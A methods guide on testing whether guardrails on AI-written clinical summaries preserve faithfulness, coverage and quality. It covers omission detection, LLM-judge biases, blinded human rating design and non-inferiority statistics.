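For the model trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories, raising abstractiveness from 18% to 71% lowered the share of sentences consistent with the source from 91% to 77%. But the drop in consistency from rewording depended heavily on the training data. At 50% abstractiveness, an estimated 84% of sentences were consistent for this model, compared with 57% for one trained on XSum. A curve of consistency against abstractiveness for one system therefore can't serve as the control for another.

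Dreyer and colleagues also propose a combined score, (2 × factuality + abstractiveness) ÷ 3. They compare this to combining precision and recall in search, because in both cases a system can easily score high on one measure by giving up the other. On the CNN and Daily Mail model, the change just described raises the combined score from 67 to 75, although more than twice as many sentences are wrong. The score might suit research on paraphrasing, but a hospital should not use it to choose a guardrail.

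Evidence from newer models is thinner. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) describes a method that makes three small open models copy more from the source. At each step, it adds a fixed bonus to the score of any token that would complete a pair of adjacent tokens from the source. In 50 comparisons of Llama 3.1 8B summaries with and without the bonus, people found the summary with the bonus more faithful in 18%, less faithful in 8% and equal in 74%. Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant, but with nine wins and four losses, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.27. Readability was equal in all 50 pairs. They acknowledge that the method makes summaries less abstractive, but they didn't compare it with a control that copied equally often, so they haven't shown that it does more than copying would.

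The strongest models may also stay close to the source. Liu and colleagues found that all five of their models followed the order of the source more closely than human writers did and compressed it less, though neither finding directly measures copied words. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), which studies conversational replies rather than summaries, reports that models given background knowledge often copy it outright, and that the trade-off between fidelity and expressive writing is sharper in smaller models.

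A team can draw a rough curve for its own system without training anything. It asks the baseline model for summaries at several levels of closeness to the source's wording, then plots faithfulness against the share of copied words. If the guarded system lies above the curve, it is more faithful than its copying alone would explain. A system on the curve may still be useful, because a night doctor might not mind copied sentences, but simply asking the baseline model to quote the note would achieve the same result with less effort.

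### Finding what is missing

An omission leaves no text to check, so someone has to decide what the summary should include and then confirm what is missing. Two methods from 2026 do this differently.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, start from a fact that somebody has already chosen, such as the penicillin allergy. They change that fact in the source, for instance from "penicillin" to "latex", and leave the summary alone. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is given the original source and given the altered one. A summary that mentions penicillin should become much less probable after the change, while one that omits the allergy should hardly be affected. In symbols, the effect is

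Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability of each summary token. A small Δ suggests an omission. Averaging Δ over two or three different replacements makes it more reliable.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained the chosen fact and the other left it out or blurred it, for example by replacing "nearly three quarters" of schools with "a large share". This makes the method relevant to guardrails that push a model towards vagueness. The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than one with it. Guessing would give 0.5. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four open models, while the best measure that compares only texts scored 0.640. When the researchers altered the source using replacements meant for other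 documents, AUROC fell to about 0.54, so the signal depends on changing the right fact.

It also depends on wording. Rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning should leave Δ near zero, but often it didn't. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the order of the two summaries. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such rewordings, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, no better than the best text-only measure. Twelve of the 80 pairs were defective, though excluding them changed the main results little. The method needs access to token probabilities, and the test used at most 3,500 characters of each source, far less than a hospital record. For now, the method is a research tool unsuited to measuring coverage in a guardrail test.

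*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a summary includes the important facts. Clinicians have written summaries of hospital stays for decades, so past records show what they thought worth including. The researchers took 5,000 admissions with 2.9 million source sentences and had GPT-5-mini mark whether the clinician's summary reflected each sentence. They then trained a small model to predict those marks. For a new admission, this model ranks all the source sentences by importance, and an LLM judge checks whether the generated summary covers the top 100. OmitEHR lists any that the summary leaves out.

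Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries. They also reviewed ten from a pipeline in which an LLM scored the importance of every sentence. The clinicians did not know which system had produced each candidate.

| | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
| Candidates confirmed by both | 71 of 250 (28%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |
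| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR also cost about one-sixth as much, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, because it doesn't send the whole record to an LLM. The clinicians' verdicts are more convincing than the paper's larger automatic test. In that test, OmitEHR only narrowly beat GPT-5-mini at predicting GPT-5-mini's own labels, even though OmitEHR had been trained on such labels.

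The review also included no decoys, such as facts that the summary did cover, so nobody knows how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a false candidate. Each candidate came with a short machine-written explanation of its context, which may have swayed them. This weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison between the two systems, since it applied to both.

More importantly, the review checked whether the listed candidates were real omissions but didn't measure how many real omissions the list missed. In the automatic test, the top 100 candidates contained on average only 52% of the sentences labelled important. Omissions outside the top 100 never appear on the list, and the model also learns to miss information that clinicians habitually leave out.

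OmitEHR is convenient for a guardrail test because it ranks sentences by importance using only the source. It therefore checks both summaries of a document against the same 100 sentences, and only the coverage results can differ. The team can use OmitEHR to look for new omissions across hundreds of documents, then count the missing key facts by hand in a smaller sample.

### When the measure follows the guardrail

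A guardrail's score means little if the checker that filters the summaries also grades them. Suppose the baseline summaries contain 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and the guardrail deletes the 50 that its checker detects. If the same checker grades both versions and gives the same verdicts, unsupported claims appear to fall from 5% to zero. The real fall is from 10% to 5.3%, because 50 of the remaining 950 claims are still unsupported. The guardrail also deletes any supported claim that the checker wrongly rejects, and that deletion counts as another error removed.

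Rewriting systems such as LLM-ReSum have this weakness by design, because one judge both directs the rewriting and scores the outcome. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system that diagnoses and corrects hallucinations in clinical summaries, uses a Llama model to score its results for hallucination, factual consistency, completeness and coherence. Such scores are stronger evidence when the judge makes different mistakes from the diagnosis step. Using a different model as the judge helps, but two models can miss the same errors, so only human labels can confirm the scores.

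A fidelity measure can also reward the wrong thing, so that a guardrail scores better by making summaries longer or closer to copies of the source. The pilot study by Jaaouine and King used overlap with the abstract as a proxy for the absence of hallucinations. The average over six overlap scores was 0.545 with the plain prompt, 0.632 when the prompt repeated two key sentences and 0.680 when it repeated two random ones. A word-for-word copy of the abstract would have come close to a perfect 1. A prompt that asked for a "concise abstract" had the lowest score, 0.505, as one would expect if shorter texts share fewer words with the source.

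In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised the symptoms, medicines and journal entries that patients had recorded in an app, and a Mistral model scored 103 of the summaries. Some got very low marks for completeness, which suggested missing clinical information, but the researchers read them and found the main reason was that the summary had not repeated the patient's name after the first sentence, as the prompt required. A privacy guardrail that removes names would therefore look harmful on this score even if the summaries kept every medical fact.

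The low marks for faithfulness are harder to interpret. Ahmad and colleagues read all 23 summaries that got less than full marks, but they explain the failures inconsistently. One passage of their paper attributes most of them to factual slips and unsupported inferences, and another attributes most of them to broken instructions. In one published example, the judge faulted a summary for dating an assessment to 21 November when the data gave 21 November 2025, although both refer to the same day. Nineteen hospital staff also rated summaries and were mostly positive, but they used different criteria, so the researchers could not compare their ratings directly with the judge's.

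Longer summaries also got higher completeness scores from this judge (r between 0.39 and 0.44). They may have contained more information, or the judge may have been biased toward length. A team whose guardrail shortens summaries needs to know which explanation is right, because a lower completeness score would reflect a real loss only if the longer summaries contained more information.

### Checking the judge in each condition

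Yuan and Zhang found that G-Eval, a method for scoring text with a GPT model, overestimated faithfulness compared with people. If it overestimated by the same amount with and without the guardrail, the difference between the two scores would still be right. But a guardrail removes the most obvious errors first, so G-Eval may detect a smaller share of those that remain.

The team therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy separately for baseline and guarded summaries. It draws a random sample from each, and people label every claim under the same blind procedure as in the error count, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the labels gives the judge's catch rate (the share of unsupported claims that it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of supported claims that it flags) for each system. The true rate of unsupported claims is then

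true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose 10% of baseline claims are unsupported and the judge catches 80% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 12.5% of all claims, and the formula correctly gives (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 10%. In the guarded summaries, 6% of claims are unsupported, but these errors are subtler and the judge catches only 40% of them. It flags 7.1% of all claims. A team that had checked the judge only on baseline summaries would calculate (7.1 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2.8%, and report that the guardrail had removed almost three-quarters of the errors. With the correct catch rate of 40%, the result is (7.1 − 5) ÷ (40 − 5), or 6%, a reduction of two-fifths.

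Measuring the judge's catch rate takes a lot of labelling when errors are rare. If 6% of guarded claims are unsupported, a sample of 500 contains about 30 unsupported claims, and a catch rate of 40% measured on those 30 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points. If the team can't label more claims, it should use the human labels in the sample to measure faithfulness and use the judge only to look for problems in the rest.

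Coverage needs the same check, with people marking whether each key fact appears in each summary. How well those people agree with each other is a realistic standard for the judge. When two clinicians labelled 300 sentences for Lin and colleagues, their agreement was 0.65 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5-mini's agreement with each of them was 0.45 and 0.41. Human labels may also be wrong. Both clinicians disagreed with the model on 58 sentences, and a third person who reviewed those sentences without knowing who had given which label agreed with the model on 26.

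## Collecting paired human quality ratings

The team asks people to rate the baseline and guarded summaries of the same documents, because faithfulness and coverage don't show whether a summary is easy to read, the right length or useful to its reader. The raters have to understand what the readers need, and they shouldn't know which summary the guardrail has changed.

### Choosing raters and writing the scales

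Raters should resemble the people who will read the summaries. A doctor who covers nights can judge whether a summary would let them take over Mrs Okafor's care, but not whether her daughter would understand it. People who built the guardrail shouldn't rate its output.

If the team can't recruit enough of the real readers, it can recruit other raters and test them first. In their comparison of human and model summaries, Liu and colleagues asked 787 online candidates to score summaries of 20 documents. Experts had already scored these summaries, and the researchers kept the 167 candidates whose scores followed the experts' closely enough on every dimension of quality.

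The dimensions should include whatever the guardrail is likely to damage, such as readability if it deletes sentences. Each dimension also needs anchors, which are short descriptions of what particular scores mean. Without them, one rater's 3 may be another's 4. The clinic might use these:

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important content | Lacks a fact whose absence could harm the patient | Has every fact that affects safety but lacks some useful detail | Has everything the next doctor needs |
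| Readability | Makes sense only after rereading | Clear, with a few awkward or disjointed sentences | Reads smoothly throughout |
| Concision | Mostly padding or repetition | Some padding | No padding |
| Usefulness | The doctor would have to read the whole note | The doctor would have to look up one or two points | The doctor could take over from the summary alone |

One overall score can hide a trade-off between dimensions of quality. On five-point scales, Liu and colleagues' raters scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than model summaries for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for coherence.

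The same study tested a rewriting guardrail, in which each model checked its own draft for errors and omissions and then revised it. On faithfulness, human summaries beat the models' ordinary summaries in 68% of comparisons and the revised ones in 64%. On conciseness, the human win rate rose from 49% to 56%. Revision may have made the summaries slightly more faithful and slightly wordier, although differences this small could be due to chance in a sample of 120 documents.

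### Scores, preferences and better-or-worse marks

Raters can score each summary separately, choose the better of the two, or compare them on a scale from "clearly worse" to "clearly better".

| Format | What it detects well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | Whether each summary is good enough, and which aspect of quality changed | Small differences between similar summaries |
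| Direct preference | Small differences, at little cost in time | The size of the difference, and whether both summaries are bad |
| Better-or-worse scale | How many summaries improved or got worse, and roughly by how much | Which aspect changed, and whether both summaries are bad |

In *PAIR-SAFE*, Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used both separate scores and a better-or-worse scale to evaluate the same guardrail. The guardrail checks a chatbot's replies to people seeking mental health support. An LLM judge compares each reply with a clinical standard for counselling, and the chatbot rewrites any that fall short.

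For the separate scores, 60 mental health professionals each read conversations with a single reply and rated that reply on seven scales. The revised replies did significantly better on six of the seven. The average safety rating, for example, rose from 4.03 to 4.43.

A clinician on the research team then compared 48 randomly chosen pairs of original and revised replies, rating each revision from 1 (clearly worse) to 5 (clearly better), with 3 meaning no meaningful change or a neutral trade-off. The clinician rated 30 revisions better, 8 about the same and 10 worse. About a fifth of the revisions therefore made the reply worse, which the rise in the averages did not show.

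The clinician also identified the damage: some revisions had replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which gave the person less opportunity to talk about their own reasons for change. None of the seven scales measured this, so even a large drop in that opportunity would not have changed the scores.

This comparison relied on one rater, who was a co-author, and the wording of the scale identified the revised reply. A guardrail team can avoid both weaknesses. To avoid the second, it can label the summaries A and B, use a scale from "A is clearly better" to "B is clearly better", and convert the marks afterwards.

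Direct preferences are faster to collect than scores and can be more sensitive. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers scored each piece of work against a detailed list of criteria on some tasks and chose the better of two pieces on others. Their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, while their scores matched it 54.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one piece took 4.7. The scores matched the intended order less often partly because two pieces got the same mark on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

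A preference between two summaries doesn't show whether either is acceptable. Suppose both summaries of Mrs Okafor's note omit her penicillin allergy, but the guarded one reads more smoothly. A rater who prefers it records a win for the guardrail, even though the night doctor still wouldn't learn about the allergy, which is the most important fact. If the rater scored the summaries separately, both would get 1 for important content.

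Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, found this gap in a large set of clinicians' judgments of medical answers. The clinicians compared answers from 13 models without knowing which model had written which, and also scored them for harmlessness and accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first by preference, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were in the range the researchers define as a clinically meaningful failure. DeepSeek-Chat ranked third, with 5.0% of its ratings in that range. Because the models answered different sets of questions, we can't tell from these figures which is safer, but a model can clearly rank high on preference and still often fail on harmlessness.

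Elhassan and colleagues also examined 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician had scored both answers. The preferred answer was more harmful than the rejected one in only 4.0% of comparisons and no safer in 46.0%. The researchers treat that 46.0% as votes without a positive safety signal, but it includes pairs in which both answers were equally safe. Clinicians in this study rarely chose the more harmful answer, so the main problem with their preferences is that they don't indicate how safe the chosen answer was.

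In a guardrail test, it is therefore best to have each rater score both summaries of a document on every dimension, then mark which one is better overall. If the guardrail left a summary unchanged, raters don't need to see the pair, but the team must still count it as "no difference". Leaving these pairs out would make a guardrail that spoils a few summaries look as though it spoils most of them.

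### Showing raters the source

Suppose the baseline summary contains "Dr Lind has stopped her ramipril and started an antibiotic", but the antibiotic is a hallucination. The guardrail removes it, leaving "Dr Lind has stopped her ramipril". A rater who hasn't read the note would probably think the guarded version had left out a treatment and give it a lower rating.

Raters without the source also can't notice a fact that both summaries lack, unless they know the patient or the text has an obvious gap, such as "switched to another drug" without the drug's name. If only one summary mentions a penicillin allergy, they can see the difference but can't tell whether that summary invented the allergy or the other omitted it.

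Raters can judge a summary's correctness more reliably against the source than against another summary. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, asked 15 surgeons to rate AI summaries of 10 patients' hospital stays by comparing each with a physician's summary of the same stay. Of the 150 correctness ratings, 35 were a 1 or a 2 out of 5, and 26 of those were for apparent errors in the number of days since surgery. The researchers then checked the dates against the patients' records and found such errors in four of the 10 physicians' summaries but in none of the AI summaries. Many of the AI's low scores were therefore for disagreeing with a mistaken physician's summary.

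When a source is long, raters may fail to find facts that are in it. To help them, the team can take the list of key facts it made to measure coverage and link each fact to the passage that contains it. The team can also ask raters to score readability before they open the source, since a real reader may never open it.

### Hiding which summary is which

Each rater should see the two summaries in random order, with the same layout and no system names. The text itself may still reveal the condition. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 50 questions about mouth cancer, with and without passages from the German treatment guideline. Answers written with the guideline often cited it, so a program removed the citations before three experts rated the answers.

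The experts also guessed whether each answer had used the guideline, and 98.5% of their 1,498 guesses were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that experts recognised the answers written with the guideline because they were more complete and better grounded. Length may also have helped, since those answers averaged 264 words and the others 484.

Because the blinding had failed, the researchers used records of which passages the system had retrieved as their main evidence, instead of the experts' ratings. The share of answers with citations that matched those passages rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. This measure is objective but is weak evidence of quality, because a model without the passages can't cite them.

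Next, they used an LLM judge, without telling it which condition each answer came from. By its count, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. They treated the experts' accuracy ratings, which rose by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, as supporting evidence. A guardrail team in this position could rely more on its counts of errors and missing key facts than on usefulness scores, because raters' expectations affect the counts less.

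People can also recognise the source of an unlabelled text. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), headache specialists wrote short reviews of clinical questions, and three AI systems answered the same questions. Other specialists in the group then read the four versions and picked out the human one in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their clues included typing mistakes in the human versions and false statements in the AI versions that they were systematic reviews.

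Baseline and guarded summaries are easier to disguise because the same model usually writes both. A guardrail can still leave traces, such as a stock phrase ("The note does not specify"), an abrupt gap or a shorter text. The team should look for these traces in a pilot and remove any it can without changing the content, but it can't hide flags that appear in the text.

After the last rating, the team should ask raters which summary in each pair they think the guardrail changed, and why. If they are right much more than half the time, their expectations may have influenced their scores. But they might also guess correctly because the guardrail made the summary better or worse, and their reasons help to distinguish the two explanations.

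Both summaries also need ratings from the same round. When Vollmer and colleagues' experts scored one system's answers a second time, after the program had removed the citations, the average accuracy score rose from 3.80 to 4.78, a larger change than the effect of the guideline itself. A team that rated its baseline in March and its guardrail in June could easily mistake such a change for an improvement.

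### Piloting, training and attention checks

A pilot, or small trial run, shows whether raters understand the instructions and how long the work takes, but it doesn't guarantee good ratings. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, ran three pilots before asking 124 online workers to mark errors in short, AI-written hotel highlights. The workers were native English speakers with good records on the recruitment platform. They earned £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour if they passed two attention checks.

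Only 24% passed. One check described a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River, so the planted error was hard to miss for anyone who read both texts. Experts at the hotel search company Trivago then reviewed 60 of the workers' error marks and found that 32 (53%) were on text that contained no error. The problem was worse for long hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as false.

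Attention checks should include faulty summaries to catch raters who skim, and sound ones to catch raters who report errors in every summary. A guardrail team can also include a few pairs of identical summaries, because a rater who often prefers one of two identical texts isn't judging their content. Before seeing any ratings, the team should decide how many failed checks will exclude a rater, so that raters' preferences can't influence the cutoff.

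Training teaches raters to apply the anchors in the same way. Vollmer and colleagues' experts scored 10 trial answers together and discussed their disagreements before the main study. During rating, Liu and colleagues repeated 5% of the samples to see whether each rater scored consistently, measured agreement between raters after every 20 samples, and sent reminders when agreement fell too low.

### Measuring agreement

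The intraclass correlation is a common measure of agreement between raters. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the summaries, rather than from differences between raters or chance. A value of 1 means that all of the variation comes from real differences between the summaries.

In Gao and colleagues' study, the 15 surgeons' ratings of overall quality had an intraclass correlation of 0.62 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.88), so their agreement could have been poor or very good. The interval was wide because they rated only 10 cases. With three surgeons rating each case, the same 150 ratings could have covered 50 cases.

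The 0.62 figure also describes the average score of all 15 surgeons. The standard formula for converting it gives 0.62 ÷ (15 − 14 × 0.62), or about 0.10, for a single surgeon and about 0.25 for an average of three. A team that copied the study's scales but used two or three raters per summary should therefore expect much noisier scores. Agreement may have been low partly because all 10 summaries came from one system and were similar in quality, which left few differences for raters to agree on.

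High agreement doesn't make ratings valid. Vollmer and colleagues' experts reached an agreement of 0.965 in the round where they recognised nearly every answer written with the guideline. Raters who share an expectation will agree because of it. Liu and colleagues also excluded raters whose scores differed too much from everyone else's, then calculated agreement among those who remained. This removes careless raters, but it also raises the agreement figure and can exclude a careful rater who notices what others miss.

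### Recording time and comments

Careful rating is slow. The specialists in Lozano and colleagues' study spent more than 120 hours on 200 reviews of summaries, or about 36 minutes each. If a rater needs 10 minutes for a pair, having two raters assess each of 400 documents takes about 133 hours in total. A team without that much rater time should rate a random sample of the documents. Rating times also help identify careless work, since nobody can compare two summaries with a long hospital record in 20 seconds.

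Comments can explain differences that don't show up in the scores. In Lozano and colleagues' study, specialists started each summary at 10 points and took off one for each flaw. Human summaries averaged 9.14 for correctness and those by Anthropic's Sonnet 9.12, with identical averages for conciseness. Yet the specialists ranked the human version first in 26 of 50 cases. In their comments, they valued drug doses, good references, and a writer who interpreted the evidence instead of listing it. One specialist correctly identified the human summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dose ranges. A guardrail that removes numbers as a precaution could therefore make summaries less useful without lowering their correctness scores.

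### Length and polish

Raters often prefer longer texts, which matters because most guardrails change the length of a summary. Elhassan and colleagues found that the medical answers clinicians preferred were generally longer than those they rejected. They also report that "surface" features predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit). This doesn't show that clinicians cared more about appearance than safety, because the surface features included not only length but also the clinicians' own scores for clarity and completeness, and completeness is part of an answer's substance.

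Yang and colleagues tested length more directly. In their original comparisons, the better legal work also tended to be longer. They had the model rewrite the weaker piece to reverse which one was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps good work as much as being shorter hurts it. They also caution that length may be part of quality in legal work, where thorough analysis takes space.

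*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows that an answer's length can be a proxy for its completeness. Among answers to the same question, six LLM judges gave longer ones higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, and the longer answers tended to meet more of the marking criteria. Extra words that met no criterion did not raise the score. One family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, but the two families' average scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868).

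Raters may mark down summaries from a guardrail that deletes doubtful claims because it removed useful content or because they like longer texts. To separate the two, the team can ask the baseline model for a summary as short as the guarded one and have raters compare the two short summaries as well. If the guarded summary loses to the full-length baseline but does as well as the short one, length probably explains the loss. The comparison with the full-length baseline should remain the main result, because readers will receive the shorter text.

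Polished writing can mislead raters in the same way. A rewriting guardrail may turn a clumsy but complete draft into smooth prose that omits a patient's allergy. Scoring readability and important content separately reveals such omissions, especially if raters check the key facts before they score the content.

### Extending the ratings with an LLM judge

People can rarely rate every summary, so an LLM judge can apply the same scales to the rest. Liu and colleagues had people rate summaries of 1,820 samples and then used LLM judges on 11,499. On the human-rated samples, the judges agreed with the human majority on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs, depending on the judge and the dimension.

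Judges can be much less reliable on other tasks. When Schmidtová and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark errors in the hotel highlights, it marked 556, while two sets of human workers marked 320 and 315. OpenAI's o3-mini passed the attention checks that most of the workers failed, but it marked far too few errors, so a judge that notices an obvious planted error may still miss subtle ones.

LLM judges also tend to favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines LLM judges of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking on one set of questions. Some of that rise may have occurred because the longer answers were better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, provides better evidence of bias because it looks at pairs that people had rated as equal. When a judge picked a winner in these pairs, it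 picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. The judges also tended to favour whichever response came first, so a team should run every pair in both orders.

These biases don't cancel out in a guardrail test if the guarded summaries are consistently shorter. The team should therefore check the judge against a random sample of human ratings in each condition, as it does for fidelity. A judge that agrees closely with human raters may still share their bias. Vollmer and colleagues raise this possibility about their own judge, which correlated strongly with their experts (0.81).

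The judge is most useful for deciding which summaries to examine next. For example, if its scores fall sharply for summaries of long records, the team can send more of those pairs to human raters.

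## Deciding whether quality has held

Raters will almost never give the baseline and guarded summaries the same average score, so the team needs to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of quality it will accept. Suppose the hospital sets a margin of 0.2 points on a five-point usefulness scale before the test. Raters then score both summaries of each of the hospital's 400 test documents. The average change (guarded score minus baseline score) is −0.06, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.9.

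### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Many researchers report that quality held if the change doesn't differ significantly from zero. But for the same average change, a smaller test gives a higher p-value, so it looks more reassuring even though it contains much less information. With 400 documents, the standard error of the average change is 0.9 ÷ √400, or 0.045, and the p-value is 0.18. If the hospital had rated only 50 documents and found the same average change, the p-value would have been 0.64.

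A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data would not be surprising if the true change in quality were zero. The same data might be no more surprising if the guardrail had meaningfully lowered quality. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

Evaluations of AI summaries contain the same inference. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* calls the two kinds of narrative "comparable" in overall quality because the model's averaged 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' 3.77, with a p-value of 0.21. For a difference of −0.10, that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.26 to 0.06. The model's narratives may have been just as good, but the data don't rule out that they were a quarter of a point worse.

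### Testing against the margin

A non-inferiority test assumes that the guardrail lowers quality by at least the margin unless the data show otherwise. The team calculates a 95% interval for the average change, and the guardrail passes if the whole interval lies above −0.2. If the true loss is as large as the margin, the chance of wrongly passing is at most 2.5%. Drug regulators use this rule when a company compares a new drug with an established one. It appears in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) and the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

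With 400 documents, the interval is −0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.045, or −0.15 to 0.03, so usefulness held. With 50 documents, it is −0.31 to 0.19, so the change in usefulness isn't significant, but a loss beyond the margin is still possible. The table includes two other results to show that significance and non-inferiority are separate findings.

| Documents | Average change | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Loss of 0.2 ruled out? |
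|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.06 | −0.31 to 0.19 | No | No |
| 50 | −0.30 | −0.55 to −0.05 | Yes | No |
| 400 | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | −0.06 | −0.10 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes |

With 2,000 documents, the guardrail has almost certainly made the summaries slightly less useful, but by an amount the hospital had agreed to accept. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures how the software around a model affects the safety of its answers, reports a similar case. One arrangement of that software made a statistically significant difference to the share of safe answers (p = 0.017), but the difference was reliably smaller than 2 percentage points.

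An equivalence test also sets an upper limit, so the whole confidence interval has to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Lakens describes the usual method, which runs one test against each limit and requires both to succeed. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is equivalent to checking that a 90% interval lies within the limits, whereas EMA asks for a 95% interval.

Equivalence is the wrong standard for most guardrails because it rejects improvements. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a test for whether a language model can replace human labellers. Models better than the humans passed the non-inferiority version 98.4% of the time and the equivalence version 3.0% of the time. Equivalence would suit a hospital that wanted its summaries to stay the same in some respect, such as length.

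### How many documents the test needs

The power of a test is its chance of succeeding when the guardrail really is acceptable. To pass, the observed change has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above −0.2. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true change has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, because a normally distributed result falls further than that below its true value only 20% of the time. The gap between the true change and −0.2 therefore has to be 2.802 standard errors, which gives

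number of documents = (2.802 × standard deviation ÷ gap)²

If the guardrail doesn't change quality, the gap is 0.2 and the hospital needs 159 documents. If the true change is −0.06, the gap is only 0.14 and it needs 325. The planned 400 are enough in both cases. An equivalence test with the same 2.5% error rate on each side would need 213 documents even if quality didn't change.

The number of documents needed rises quickly as the margin narrows. With a margin of 0.1, the hospital would need 636 documents if the true change were zero and almost 4,000 if it were −0.06. A team that expects some loss should therefore include it when calculating the sample size.

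*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a similar formula for detecting a difference between two models, and recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing overall averages. In the hospital's test, the changes would have the standard deviation of 0.9 used above if single scores had a standard deviation of 1 and the scores of a document's two summaries correlated at about 0.6. Rating different documents for the two systems would require 393 documents per system, instead of 159 shared by both.

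Miller also shows how repeated sampling reduces noise. In an example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one allows the test to reliably detect a difference of 7.5 percentage points rather than 13.2. Extra ratings can do the same for summaries, though extra documents are usually a better use of raters' time. Suppose the total variance is 0.81, of which 0.45 comes from inconsistency within and between raters. Using three independent raters per document would cut the 0.45 to 0.15. The test would then need 101 documents instead of 159, but 303 rated pairs instead of 159.

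Documents that resemble each other provide less information than the same number of unrelated documents. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. If the standard error also tripled for the hospital's 400 documents because many came from the same patients, the interval would widen to −0.32 to 0.20, and the test would no longer show that usefulness had held.

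### Justifying the margin

A margin of 0.2 points of usefulness is hard to judge on its own, so the team should translate it into practical consequences. An average loss of 0.2 could mean that one summary in five loses a point, or that one in ten loses two. Suppose each lost point makes the night doctor spend two more minutes in the record. A loss of 0.2 then adds an average of 24 seconds per summary, or 12 minutes on a night with 30 summaries, and the hospital can decide whether safer summaries are worth that time.

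*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, also prefers margins based on a practical requirement over round numbers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which uses a margin of 2 percentage points to compare the accuracy of decision models, recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a review. The score for important content should therefore have a narrower margin than the score for readability, because a low score can mean a risk of harm to a patient.

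The margin also has to be small compared with the benefit of having the summaries at all. In FDA's guidance, it can never exceed the established drug's whole effect over a placebo, and it is usually smaller. For example, past trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, showed that it lowered the death rate after a heart attack by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. FDA required a rival drug to preserve at least half of that benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points, half the lower limit. If AI summaries are only 0.3 points more useful than the hospital's old template, a margin of 0.2 would let the guardrail remove up to two-thirds of the gain. EMA adds that preserving a fixed fraction isn't enough to justify a margin, since losing half of a large benefit can still be serious.

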